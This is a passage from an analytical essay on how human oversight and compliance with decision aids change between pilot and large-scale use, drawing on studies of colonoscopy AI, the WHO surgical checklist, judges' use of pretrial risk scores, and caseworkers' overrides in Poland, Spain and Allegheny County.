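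Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The records lacked a reason for the colonoscopy in 37% of cases. They also lacked inspection times, so the study cannot show whether endoscopists hurried. Detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, so part of the fall could be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not fall.

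Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. The difference hardly matters to a patient examined on a day without AI, but it matters to a hospital. Doctors might resume searching carefully within days of losing the AI, but they would need retraining to regain a lost skill.

### Later tests of the Polish result

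Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. The odds ratio for after compared with before was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish decline unlikely. Detection did not decline among the inexperienced endoscopists either, but some performed fewer than 30 procedures after the AI was removed.

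Yuichi Mori co-wrote both the Polish and Norwegian studies, and their results may be compatible. In Poland, endoscopists still had AI on other days, while in Norway they knew it was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. Early results from a British trial also fit this explanation. Olabintan, Marynina and colleagues (2025), in *A Nationwide study of Artificial Intelligence in Adenoma Detection*, report that at the first eight hospitals to finish, detection rose with AI and returned to its original level when researchers switched the AI off after three months.

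A Japanese study comes closer to repeating the Polish comparison. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put AI in half of one hospital's endoscopy rooms and tracked detection rates in all of them for three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and endoscopists who had started with high detection rates improved. This is evidence against even a temporary loss of skill, although three years of practice could have improved the endoscopists enough to hide one. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the findings reassuring but notes that the study team included developers of the AI.

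*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Given the later results, doctors who learned to work without AI seem unlikely to lose their skill permanently within months.

Doctors who train with AI from the start may not develop a skill that their older colleagues already have. An editorial on the veterans' study, reported in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, warns that AI might hide such a weakness until the doctors work without it. The little evidence so far is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those trained without it, but the study included only six endoscopists.

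## The surgical safety checklist, from pilot to mandate

Software updates and complacency towards machines complicate comparisons between early and later use of AI. Neither affects the World Health Organization's (WHO) surgical safety checklist, a page of questions that people ask one another aloud, so it helps to isolate what happens when a well-supported pilot becomes a general requirement.

### What the team checks

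The surgical team goes through the checklist's 19 items in three stages. Before anaesthesia, at least a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, the procedure and the part of the body, and check for allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy bleeding. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the critical steps, and the team confirms that the patient has had any antibiotics they need within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that no needles, sponges or instruments are missing, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

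### The eight-hospital pilot

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities including Toronto, London, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

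The hospitals had a lot of help. Each had a local investigator to lead the project, management support, and a full-time data collector with no clinical duties. The lead researchers visited every site, and local investigators learned where their hospital was falling short before introducing the checklist. Each hospital used the checklist in only one to four operating rooms.

It isn't clear how the checklist achieved so much. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. At one hospital, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, plausibly because the correct use of antibiotics rose from 30% to 96%. But at another, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though teams completed all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced. That improvement might be due to the new team briefings, which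 nobody measured, to chance, or to extra care by staff who knew about the study. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room did not account for the overall result, but teams without an observer presumably also knew that their hospital was taking part.

### The requirement in Ontario

Four countries had set up national checklist programmes by the time the results appeared in January 2009, according to Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

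*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared two three-month periods at each of 101 Ontario hospitals, one ending three months before the hospital adopted a checklist and the other starting three months after.

| | Pilot, before | Pilot, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations studied | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
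| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, even though hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in spring 2010 and at least 98% after that. Ontario's rates started lower partly because about 61% of the operations were day surgery. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the fall in deaths from 1.71% to 1.58% was also not significant.

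The odds ratio for death in Ontario was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). This interval rules out anything close to the halving in the pilot but is compatible with a reduction of up to about 20%. The pilot's estimate was imprecise because it relied on only about 90 deaths, and a rough calculation from them gives a plausible reduction of 20% to 65%. A true reduction of about 20% would therefore just about fit both studies.

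### The dispute over Ontario

Atul Gawande, a surgeon who led the development of the checklist, argued in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the Ontario study was too small, measured results too early, and tested a mandate that came with little support. He contrasted it with a programme at 74 US veterans' hospitals, which gave surgical teams a day of training and reduced deaths by 18% compared with other hospitals. Deaths at the veterans' hospitals took three months to start falling.

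The objection about timing is hard to reconcile with the pilot, which found a large benefit even though it counted patients from the first week of checklist use. Gawande answers that a few hospitals with eager leaders can adopt a checklist in weeks, whereas a whole province needs longer. Urbach and colleagues also tried shorter and longer periods and got similar results.

The ministry did not require team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals reported using a special intervention or educational programme. These could have ranged from a day of practice to a short talk, so Ontario's training may have been better than its critics assumed or nearly worthless.

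The critics have a stronger case about compliance. A coordinator, often a nurse in the operating room, recorded whether the team had completed the checklist, but Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* points out that nobody audited these records. Bryce Taylor, who co-wrote it, had been surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's institution, where some surgeons needed repeated reminders to take the checklist seriously. *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading* reports that patients' notes indicated 100% compliance, while people watching the operations initially found 3.5%.

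Teams may also skip the checklist when patients need it most. At a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* found that staff had not filled it in for 38% of emergency operations. Such selective use can make the checklist look more effective than it is. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where, compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients with a completed checklist and 57% higher for patients with none. Leaving a form blank is unlikely to raise the risk of death that much, so staff probably completed it more often for patients who were already safer.

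Urbach and colleagues, replying to their critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), argue that the early studies overestimated the benefit. Many of the checks were already standard in North American hospitals, and earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. Poor use of the checklist in Ontario and an inflated result in the pilot could both be part of the explanation.

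### Scotland and South Carolina

Scotland introduced the checklist between 2008 and 2010 as part of a national patient safety programme. Local nurses or doctors led the work, staff received training, and teams from around the country met twice a year to compare methods. Hospitals posted charts in their operating theatres showing how often each theatre used the checklist, much as Penda's managers ranked clinicians by their responses to alerts.

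*Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland* (Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, 2019) analysed 6.8 million hospital admissions that involved an operation. The death rate was 0.76% in 2000, barely changed before 2008, and reached 0.46% in 2014. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2014 rate would have been 0.72%, so deaths were about 37% lower than expected. Most of the fall came during the checklist's roll-out, and the rate did not rebound over the next four years.

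Deaths among patients who did not have surgery did not fall similarly, which is evidence against a general improvement in hospital care. But surgery itself could have become safer for other reasons. The programme also aimed to reduce surgical infections and blood clots, and according to a statement in Medical Xpress (2019), the checklist ran "alongside a number of other surgical safety measures". Ramsay and colleagues had no comparison country and did not measure how well teams carried out the checks.

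The results in Scotland and Ontario may have been more alike than the dispute suggests. Scottish deaths fell by about 9% a year during the roll-out, or roughly 7% in nine months. Ontario deaths fell by about 8% between two periods whose midpoints were nine months apart. If Ramsay and colleagues had followed Scotland for only that long, they might not have found a clear benefit either. However, the Ontario figure could reflect chance or an existing downward trend, and it doesn't show whether deaths continued to fall.

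The South Carolina programme was voluntary and offered hospitals coaching, team training and peer support. In *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative*, Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues (2017) found that deaths within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013 at the 14 hospitals that completed the programme. At the other 44, deaths rose from 3.50% to 3.71%, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups was 22% in favour of the hospitals that finished.

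Those 14 hospitals may have been improving anyway. The two groups had similar trends before the programme, but a hospital that finished a demanding programme may also have been making other changes. In the 2019 debate *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, Urbach and Justin Dimick point out that deaths did not fall across the state as a whole. Haynes and Gawande accept that the teams most able to improve are the most likely to adopt the checklist well, but argue that even motivated teams need good tools.

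Even with good support, a checklist does not always reduce deaths. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, includes a US programme with team training, monitoring and coaching in which the death rate was 0.9% before and 1.0% after. Urbach and Dimick knew of only one published randomised trial, which covered two hospitals and found fewer complications but no significant reduction in deaths. Results from the veterans' programme and South Carolina suggest that a well-supported checklist might prevent about a fifth of surgical deaths, less than half of what the pilot implied, though neither estimate comes from a randomised trial.

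### Why benefits shrink at scale

Omar Al-Ubaydli, John List and Dana Suskind argue that promising programmes often disappoint at scale for predictable reasons. The first result may have been partly luck. Researchers may have chosen participants or sites that were especially likely to benefit. Conditions also change as a programme grows. A small project can hire the best few applicants, but a large one has to hire less capable people or pay more to attract good ones.

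The checklist pilot had several of these advantages, and few health systems would fund the same support at every hospital. Patient safety researcher Lucian Leape said in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015) that he would ask a state legislature for $10 million to introduce the checklist properly, and would expect legislators to think he was crazy.

Luck can matter even more than lost support. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) studied nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, such as a reworded letter. In trials from academic journals, the average nudge raised take-up of whatever it promoted by 8.7 percentage points. Across 126 trials, including all those run by two large US government "nudge units", the average was only 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap, or roughly five points, to selective publication in the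 journals, which small samples made worse. Differences between the nudges explain most of the rest, leaving little for poorer delivery by governments to explain.

Selective publication inflates results because a small trial needs a large estimate to reach statistical significance. Suppose a nudge truly raises take-up by 2 points and a small trial has a standard error of 4 points. Its estimate must be at least 7.8 points to be significant. If journals publish only significant successes, every published estimate from such trials will be at least 3.9 times the true effect. A large trial with a standard error of half a point needs an estimate of only about 1 point, so nearly all such trials would be published and their average estimate would be close to 2 points.

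After introducing surgical checklists, six of 101 Ontario hospitals had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about two or three of each. If only the six hospitals that improved had published their results, the checklist would have looked very effective.

If an early result was mostly luck, later results can be worse even if no one has become less careful. Restoring the pilot's training and staffing would not bring back a benefit that never existed. A second trial, ideally with the same support, would help to distinguish luck from a real benefit that was later lost.

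### Applying this to automated systems

The same selection can happen inside one organisation. Suppose ten departments each test their overseers with 20 planted errors, and the true catch rate is 60% in all of them. The top-scoring department will catch about 76% on average, purely by luck. If managers present that department as the model, they should expect a lower catch rate when they repeat the test, even in the same department.

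Records of oversight can also mislead in the same way as Ontario's compliance figures. A log may record that someone approved every output, but like a nurse's tick on a form, it doesn't show whether anyone looked.

But checking an AI output is often harder than following the checklist. A surgical team knows in advance what to confirm, and can usually confirm it by looking at the patient or the records. An overseer may follow every required step and still fail to recognise a wrong answer. The checklist studies also measured deaths and complications, not the share of errors that teams caught, so their percentages can't be used as catch rates.

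The nudge results are an even weaker guide to the size of the problem, because many nudges require someone to respond to a single message, while overseers have to keep paying attention through thousands of cases. The 70% figure is a reason to suspect luck in a small, successful pilot, but it does not mean luck explains 70% of any later fall in a catch rate.

None of the checklist studies followed the same surgical teams from a pilot into later years. Ontario's results are therefore evidence about extending a procedure to new hospitals, not about people becoming careless over time. The longest record comes from Scotland, where death rates stayed low for four years after the roll-out, but nobody measured whether the teams kept checking as carefully.

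## Judges given risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia

Court records cover much longer periods than most studies of how people check a machine. In Kentucky and Virginia, they show that judges moved towards a new risk score's recommendations and then partly moved back. This reversion is the opposite of the growing deference many people expect when a computer advises a human.

### What the scores predict and recommend

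A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. Most scores come from checklists that add up points for facts such as age and past convictions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of large urban courts, reports that most courts now use such tools before trial.

In Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer tries to interview everyone arrested on a bailable offence within 24 hours, according to Kentucky Pretrial Services' *Pretrial Reform in Kentucky* (2013). The officer also checks the person's criminal record and calculates the risk score. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) describes the version of the score used from March 2011 to mid-2013, which predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14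 to 24 high. The officer usually told a judge the risk level by phone, and the judge took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail.

The score is only a prediction, and someone still has to decide what judges should do with it. Kentucky's legislature did this with a law, effective 8 June 2011, that made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge could override the default by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

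Virginia uses its score later, at sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) explain in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that it predicts whether someone convicted of a drug, theft or fraud offence will be convicted of another felony within three years. The state recommends "diversion", usually probation or a short jail term instead of prison, for people who score below a cutoff. Officials originally set the cutoff to pick out the 25% at lowest risk. Judges see the recommendation as a ticked box on the front of the case worksheets. Judges must give written reasons for departing from the state's sentencing guidelines, but refusing to divert someone does not count as a departure.

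In both states, the judge reviews a recommendation and may override it. Courts seldom learn whether an override was right, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. These studies therefore show how often judges followed the recommendations, but not how often they caught wrong ones.

### The rise and fall in Kentucky

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, examined more than a million Kentucky criminal cases for a 2018 article, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. According to The Intercept, she found that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law made the score a mandatory part of bail decisions. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016, about four and a half years later.

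The law had a smaller effect on whether people got out of jail. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen to 100% if judges had always followed the default. Within a couple of years, the actual share had fallen below 63%. The effect was probably smaller because many defendants whom judges now released without bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home. In her article, Stevenson also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased after the law.

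Judges varied widely around these averages. Some released more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others almost never did. The median judge released only 37% this way, overriding the default in nearly two thirds of cases.

### Separating the score from the recommendation

Most of Kentucky's judges were already using the score before the law, which is a reason to doubt that they lost interest in it. The main change in June 2011 was the recommendation. Albright used this change to estimate the effect of the recommendation alone, with data on about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013.

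The law set no default for high-risk defendants, so they could serve as a comparison group. Relative to this group, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a starting rate of 31%. The officers calculated the scores the same way before and after the law, so better predictions cannot explain the rise.

Albright also looked at defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. After the law, judges were 13.7 percentage points more likely to release someone just below the line without money bail than someone just above it. The gap was already 6.1 points before the law, partly because judges react to the label "high risk" and partly because more of the defendants above the line had earlier felony convictions. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 7.6 points as the effect of the recommendation. This effect is large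 compared with the 16% of defendants just above the line whom judges released without money bail.

One difficulty is that the law also required judges to consider the score, which some may have ignored before. Albright estimates that judges had been consulting it in about 81% of cases, and adjusting for this reduces the effect near the line from 7.6 to 6.2 points. The estimate of the earlier gap is imprecise because it uses less than three months of data. Kentucky Pretrial Services also describes officers recommending supervised release without money bail for high-risk defendants, so judges had some advice in those cases too. The comparison is still valid if that practice did not change in June 2011.

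Albright argues that the default gave judges political cover. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can blame the legislature. The results fit this explanation, but Albright did not measure whether judges felt safer. Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded to it less.

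Stevenson's 13-point rise was therefore probably mostly a response to the default, and the later decline mostly a return to overriding it. Albright's data end too early to test this. The decline might have looked modest to court managers. Release without money bail rose from 31% to 46% of low- and moderate-risk cases, so judges still overrode the default in 54% of them. If, for example, half of the 15-point gain later disappeared, the override rate would have risen only to about 62%, even though the recommendation would have lost half its effect.

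### The decline in Virginia

Virginia tried an early version of its risk score in six court circuits in the late 1990s and introduced a revised one statewide in July 2002. To measure the score's influence, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants whose scores were just above or just below the cutoff. The two groups should be almost identical, except that only those below the cutoff received a recommendation for diversion. In the first two years, defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

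The overall incarceration rate did not fall, although reducing it was one of the policy's aims. Judges seem to have treated an unticked box as a reason to be harsher, which cancelled out the leniency towards low-risk defendants. There was also no clear sign that reoffending fell, even though riskier people were being sent to prison in place of less risky ones. In the main analysis, the share of offenders convicted of a new felony within three years rose by about one percentage point, and most of the other analyses showed no significant change.

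Stevenson and Doleac then repeated the comparison at the cutoff for each later pair of years. The difference in sentences was largest in the first pair, fiscal years 2003 and 2004, and shrank when they moved the window forward by one year. In most later periods, it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Judges also became less likely to divert low-risk defendants, diverting 45–50% of them in the early years and 35–40% in the later years of the data, which end in 2017.

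The comparison at the cutoff is better evidence of how much the score influenced judges than the diversion rate is. If Virginia's judges had become harsher towards everyone, the diversion rate would have fallen even if the score influenced them as much as before. But general harshness would not make judges treat people on either side of the cutoff more alike. The yearly estimates are imprecise, though, so the score could still have had some influence.

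### What a six-month evaluation would have reported

An evaluation that ended after six months would probably have made both scores look more influential than they turned out to be.

| Measure | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky: release without money bail | Up by about 13 points | Less than half of the gain left by early 2016 |
| Kentucky: low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial | Up from 63% to 67% | Below 63% within a couple of years |
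| Virginia: extra sentence length just above the cutoff | About 23% | Not clearly different from zero in most later periods |
| Virginia: low-risk defendants diverted | 45–50% | 35–40% |

The early Virginia figures come from periods longer than six months, so results for the first six months alone might have differed somewhat. A six-month evaluation there also could not have measured reoffending over three years. It might have reported that judges were using the score, and readers might have assumed that crime would fall as a result.

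Kentucky did have a six-month evaluation of a later change. In July 2013, the state replaced its own score with the Public Safety Assessment, developed by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a private foundation. The foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014) calls the outcome "truly remarkable". The share of defendants released before trial rose to 70%, from 68% over the previous four years, while the share of those released who were arrested again fell from 10% to 8.5%. The foundation noted that some cases were still open and that the final fall in pretrial crime might be closer to 10% than 15%.

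This evaluation compared six months with the average of the previous four years, which included the 2011 law and the start of the reversion, so the difference could reflect changes already under way. A longer evaluation would have had the same weakness. Later research was much less favourable. The Intercept reports that the switch had no effect on how many people Kentucky released, and the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2021) says the new score did not reduce pretrial detention, partly because judges ignored it.

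The foundation must also have counted releases differently from Stevenson and Doleac. About 90% of Kentucky defendants were low or moderate risk, so if fewer than 63% of that group were released, the overall release rate could hardly have been 70%. An organisation comparing early and later results needs to count outcomes the same way in both.

### Why judges may have gone back

Stevenson told The Intercept that Kentucky's judges "were going back to their prior ways". Habit is a plausible explanation, because nobody monitored how judges used the scores or penalised them for ignoring the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the tool was more noticeable to Virginia's judges when it was new, and that early training reminded them to use it. If so, these judges resemble the clinicians at Penda, who responded to alerts much more often once managers began coaching them.

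The reforms also left in place some of judges' reasons to be cautious. Kentucky elects its judges, and voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime but never notice a harmless person in jail. Judges' day-to-day experience is similarly one-sided. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* reports that 89% of the people released in 2018 faced no new charges before trial. A judge is more likely to hear about the other 11%, and will never find out which of the defendants kept in jail would have caused no trouble. After several years, even a judge who at first followed the default might come to think it was too lenient.

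Some of that disagreement could be justified. In Kentucky, Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose, so releasing more people did harm, though the benefits of keeping people out of jail may have outweighed it. In Virginia, the score predicted reoffending only weakly. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports that if you picked one person who reoffended and one who did not, the score would rank the reoffender as riskier about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A judge who tried the score and stopped relying on it may have made a reasonable choice.

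Virginia's judges also had a principled objection to how the score treated young defendants. It gave defendants under 30 an extra 13 points, more than the 9 points for five or more previous adult incarcerations, because young people reoffend more often. Courts have traditionally been lenient towards young people, whom they consider less responsible for their actions. Among defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23. But judges were already treating young defendants more leniently in the first two years, so this objection alone cannot explain why the score's influence later declined.

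Stevenson and Doleac also tested whether judges departed from the score because they had better information about risk. They built their own prediction model with more data on each defendant, but its predictions did not help explain when judges departed from the official score. This is some evidence that judges were not correcting the score's mistakes, although they could have noticed things in court that neither the score nor the model included.

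Changes to the scores are a less likely explanation. Virginia raised its cutoff by three points in July 2004, just as the score's influence began to fall. This added slightly riskier people to the low-risk group, so judges would have had good reason to divert fewer of them. But Stevenson and Doleac say the change affected too few defendants for them to measure its impact. They found no change in incarceration rates or sentence lengths when Virginia revised the score again in 2013. Kentucky's switch to a new score that year apparently had no effect on releases either.

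Turnover is harder to rule out. Judges who attended the early training may have retired, and their replacements may never have learned to use the score. Statewide averages would look the same if experienced judges had returned to old habits. Researchers could separate the two explanations by following only judges who served throughout, as Cha and colleagues did with doctors in Seoul. Stevenson and Doleac checked whether judges' experience was related to how strongly they responded to the score, but found no reliable pattern.

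Virginia's figures also reflect prosecutors' behaviour, since most felony convictions there follow guilty pleas, many of which include an agreed sentence. Court staff were less likely to calculate a score in such cases. The score's declining influence could therefore partly reflect changes in how lawyers negotiated.

The evidence does not show which explanation matters most. In Kentucky, habit and political incentives seem more important than the change of score. In Virginia, the novelty may have worn off or judges may have decided that the score was not much use, and these explanations are about equally plausible. Reminders from the court could help if judges' attention had faded, but would do harm if judges had correctly concluded that the score was poor.

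### Later evidence and stronger defaults

No studies from 2025 or 2026 appear to follow judges' use of risk scores over several years. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Pretrial Bills in 2022 Kentucky General Assembly Are a Mixed Bag* reports that 40% of Kentucky cases in 2018 ended in release without financial conditions. That is higher than the 32% Albright found just before the 2011 law, so some of the gain may have lasted. But Albright counted only judges' initial decisions, and the 2018 figure may include later ones. The 2018 rate also varied by county, from 5% in McCracken to 68% in Martin.

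Judges may not always revert to their old practices. New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after the state introduced a risk score as part of a much broader bail reform. Stevenson and Doleac point out that the governor appoints judges there, and that two successive governors supported the reform. This fits the idea that judges keep following a recommendation when the people who control their careers want them to, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one state that changed many things at once.

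*No Money No Problems* (2022) examines another Kentucky programme, which automatically released people arrested for certain non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours, without a judge setting bail. This prevents judges from reverting to old habits, but also from stopping a mistaken release.

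## Caseworkers and police officers who can change a computed risk score

Judges in Kentucky could override a recommendation just by saying "flight risk", and they did so more often over the years. Caseworkers and police officers answer to supervisors, and changing a score can take more effort or carry more personal risk for them. In Poland the rules discouraged overrides, and in Spain police seldom made them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrides were common, and a software fault made it possible to check whether staff were overriding the right scores.

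### Poland's profiles for unemployed people

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a report series on technology and human rights, each entry in a computer-based interview received 0 to 8 points, and an algorithm turned the points into a profile. The counsellor asked the questions and chose from a list of standard answers. A question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute. Profile I covered 2% of unemployed people, profile II 65% and profile III 33%.

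*Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire from interviewees so that they would not tailor their answers. Unemployed people could not appeal against their profile. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, called for a right of appeal after collecting statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewing officials and unemployed people.

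Counsellors could change a profile, but HIIG reports that the rules made this difficult. There appears to be no published year-by-year count of how often they did so. If the rules kept overrides rare from the start, oversight was already weak at launch and could not have weakened much afterwards. In that case, a pilot under the same rules would not have overstated how well oversight worked later, and retraining or rest breaks would not have helped a counsellor who saw a mistake but could not easily correct it.

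Counsellors who disagreed with a profile may also have been able to change it without an override, because they chose the answers that the algorithm used. They could have picked a different answer to get the profile they wanted, and a log of overrides would not record this.

### Spain's VioGén scores

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that someone who has abused a partner will do so again. The officer sees an automatic risk level, can raise it if the evidence suggests more danger, and then chooses from the protective measures attached to that level. These range from occasional discreet police checks on the abused woman at the lowest levels to an alarm button for her at the highest.

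Spanish police officers keep the VioGén algorithm's risk score about 95% of the time. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces this figure to a 2014 study. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, gives the same figure in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, though The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that the audit relied on limited data. Eticas had offered the interior ministry a free internal audit from 2018 onwards, and studied the system from outside when nothing came of the offer. Officials again put the figure at about 95% in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

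Three matching figures over ten years could mean that officers' behaviour has barely changed, or that people keep repeating one old measurement. The 2014 study also came about seven years after police began using VioGén, so it cannot show whether officers overrode the score more often at first or whether oversight in Spain was weak from the start.

Australia's ABC News quotes Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén since its early stages, as saying that very experienced officers "tend to trust the result of the tool". Overrides may therefore become rarer with practice, but he gave no figures. Officers might also have good reason to trust a tool they have seen work well.

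The Star reports that about 8% of women with a negligible score and 14% of those with a low score have reported further harm. Many of these scores may have been reasonable, because some women at low risk will still be harmed. The New York Times found that 55 of 98 women in a judicial review of killings had received a negligible or low score. We can't tell from this how often officers caught scores that were too low, since the review leaves out any woman who survived because an officer raised her score.

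The override rate limits how many errors officers could have caught. If 20% of scores are too low and officers raise 5% of scores, they catch at most a quarter of the errors. If only 5% of scores are too low, officers could in principle catch every error.

### Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, people call a hotline to report that a child may be at risk. A call screener gathers information and recommends whether to "screen in" the child, which means opening an investigation. A supervisor makes the final decision. The law requires an investigation for allegations such as sexual abuse, but staff have discretion over most reports of neglect, truancy or parental drug use.

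Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has used county records to give these discretionary reports a score from 1 to 20. In the first version, if a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the tool showed a "mandatory" screen-in. This was a default that a screener could recommend against with a supervisor's approval.

### Whether the early gains faded

The county commissioned two Stanford researchers, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, to evaluate the tool. Their *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, such as services for the family, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days.

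The share of accurate decisions rose by 10.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 13.2) when the tool came fully into use in December 2016. It then fell by about 0.47 points a month. But it had already been falling by about 0.19 points a month before the tool arrived, so the tool's advantage shrank by only about 0.28 points a month. The table shows the approximate levels that these estimates imply.

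| | December 2016 | March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 51% | 44% |
| If the earlier trend had continued | 41% | 38% |
| Difference | 10 points | 6 points |

About 40% of the initial gain had therefore disappeared after 15 months, and an evaluation that stopped after six months would have shown an average gain of more than nine points. But the fading is uncertain because the change in trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Its confidence interval ranges from the loss of nearly the whole gain to a slight increase.

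The gain also differed by race. Among white children, the average share of accurate decisions rose from 39% before the tool to 46% afterwards. Among Black children, it was 47% in both periods, because an initial jump of about eight points faded.

Another study of the same period makes it less likely that screeners lost interest in the tool. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff screened in 58% of the highest-risk reports before the tool and 71% afterwards, and that the increase lasted until their data ended in December 2017. Accuracy may have fallen for reasons outside the screeners' control. For example, a different caseworker decides whether a family needs services, and the number of children reported rose from about 1,600 to 1,900 a month.

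In a second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) compared a later version of the tool, in use from October 2019, with the period before any tool. They did not test whether the earlier gain continued to fade. They found modest improvements but could not separate the tool's effect from the effects of Covid-19 and policy changes. Removals from home within 180 days fell by 2.7 percentage points among children whom staff had chosen to screen in, but also by 1.5 points in cases where the law required an investigation and the tool played no part.

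### A software fault that tested the screeners

During the tool's first 17 months, a fault made it miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen. This resembles an experiment with planted errors, except that the errors were accidental.

Staff screened in 66% of the reports that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that carried the label by mistake. The difference suggests that they used their own judgment, although they followed most of the mistaken labels.

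Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions seem to have been sound, because more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services, compared with 15% of the others. Staff showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high but below the top range.

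A "mistaken" score here is one that differs from the score the algorithm should have produced, though that intended score may also have been wrong about the child. De-Arteaga and colleagues pooled data from the whole period, so their results do not show whether staff became better or worse at spotting errors over time. The county has since fixed the fault, so repeating the test would require planting errors.

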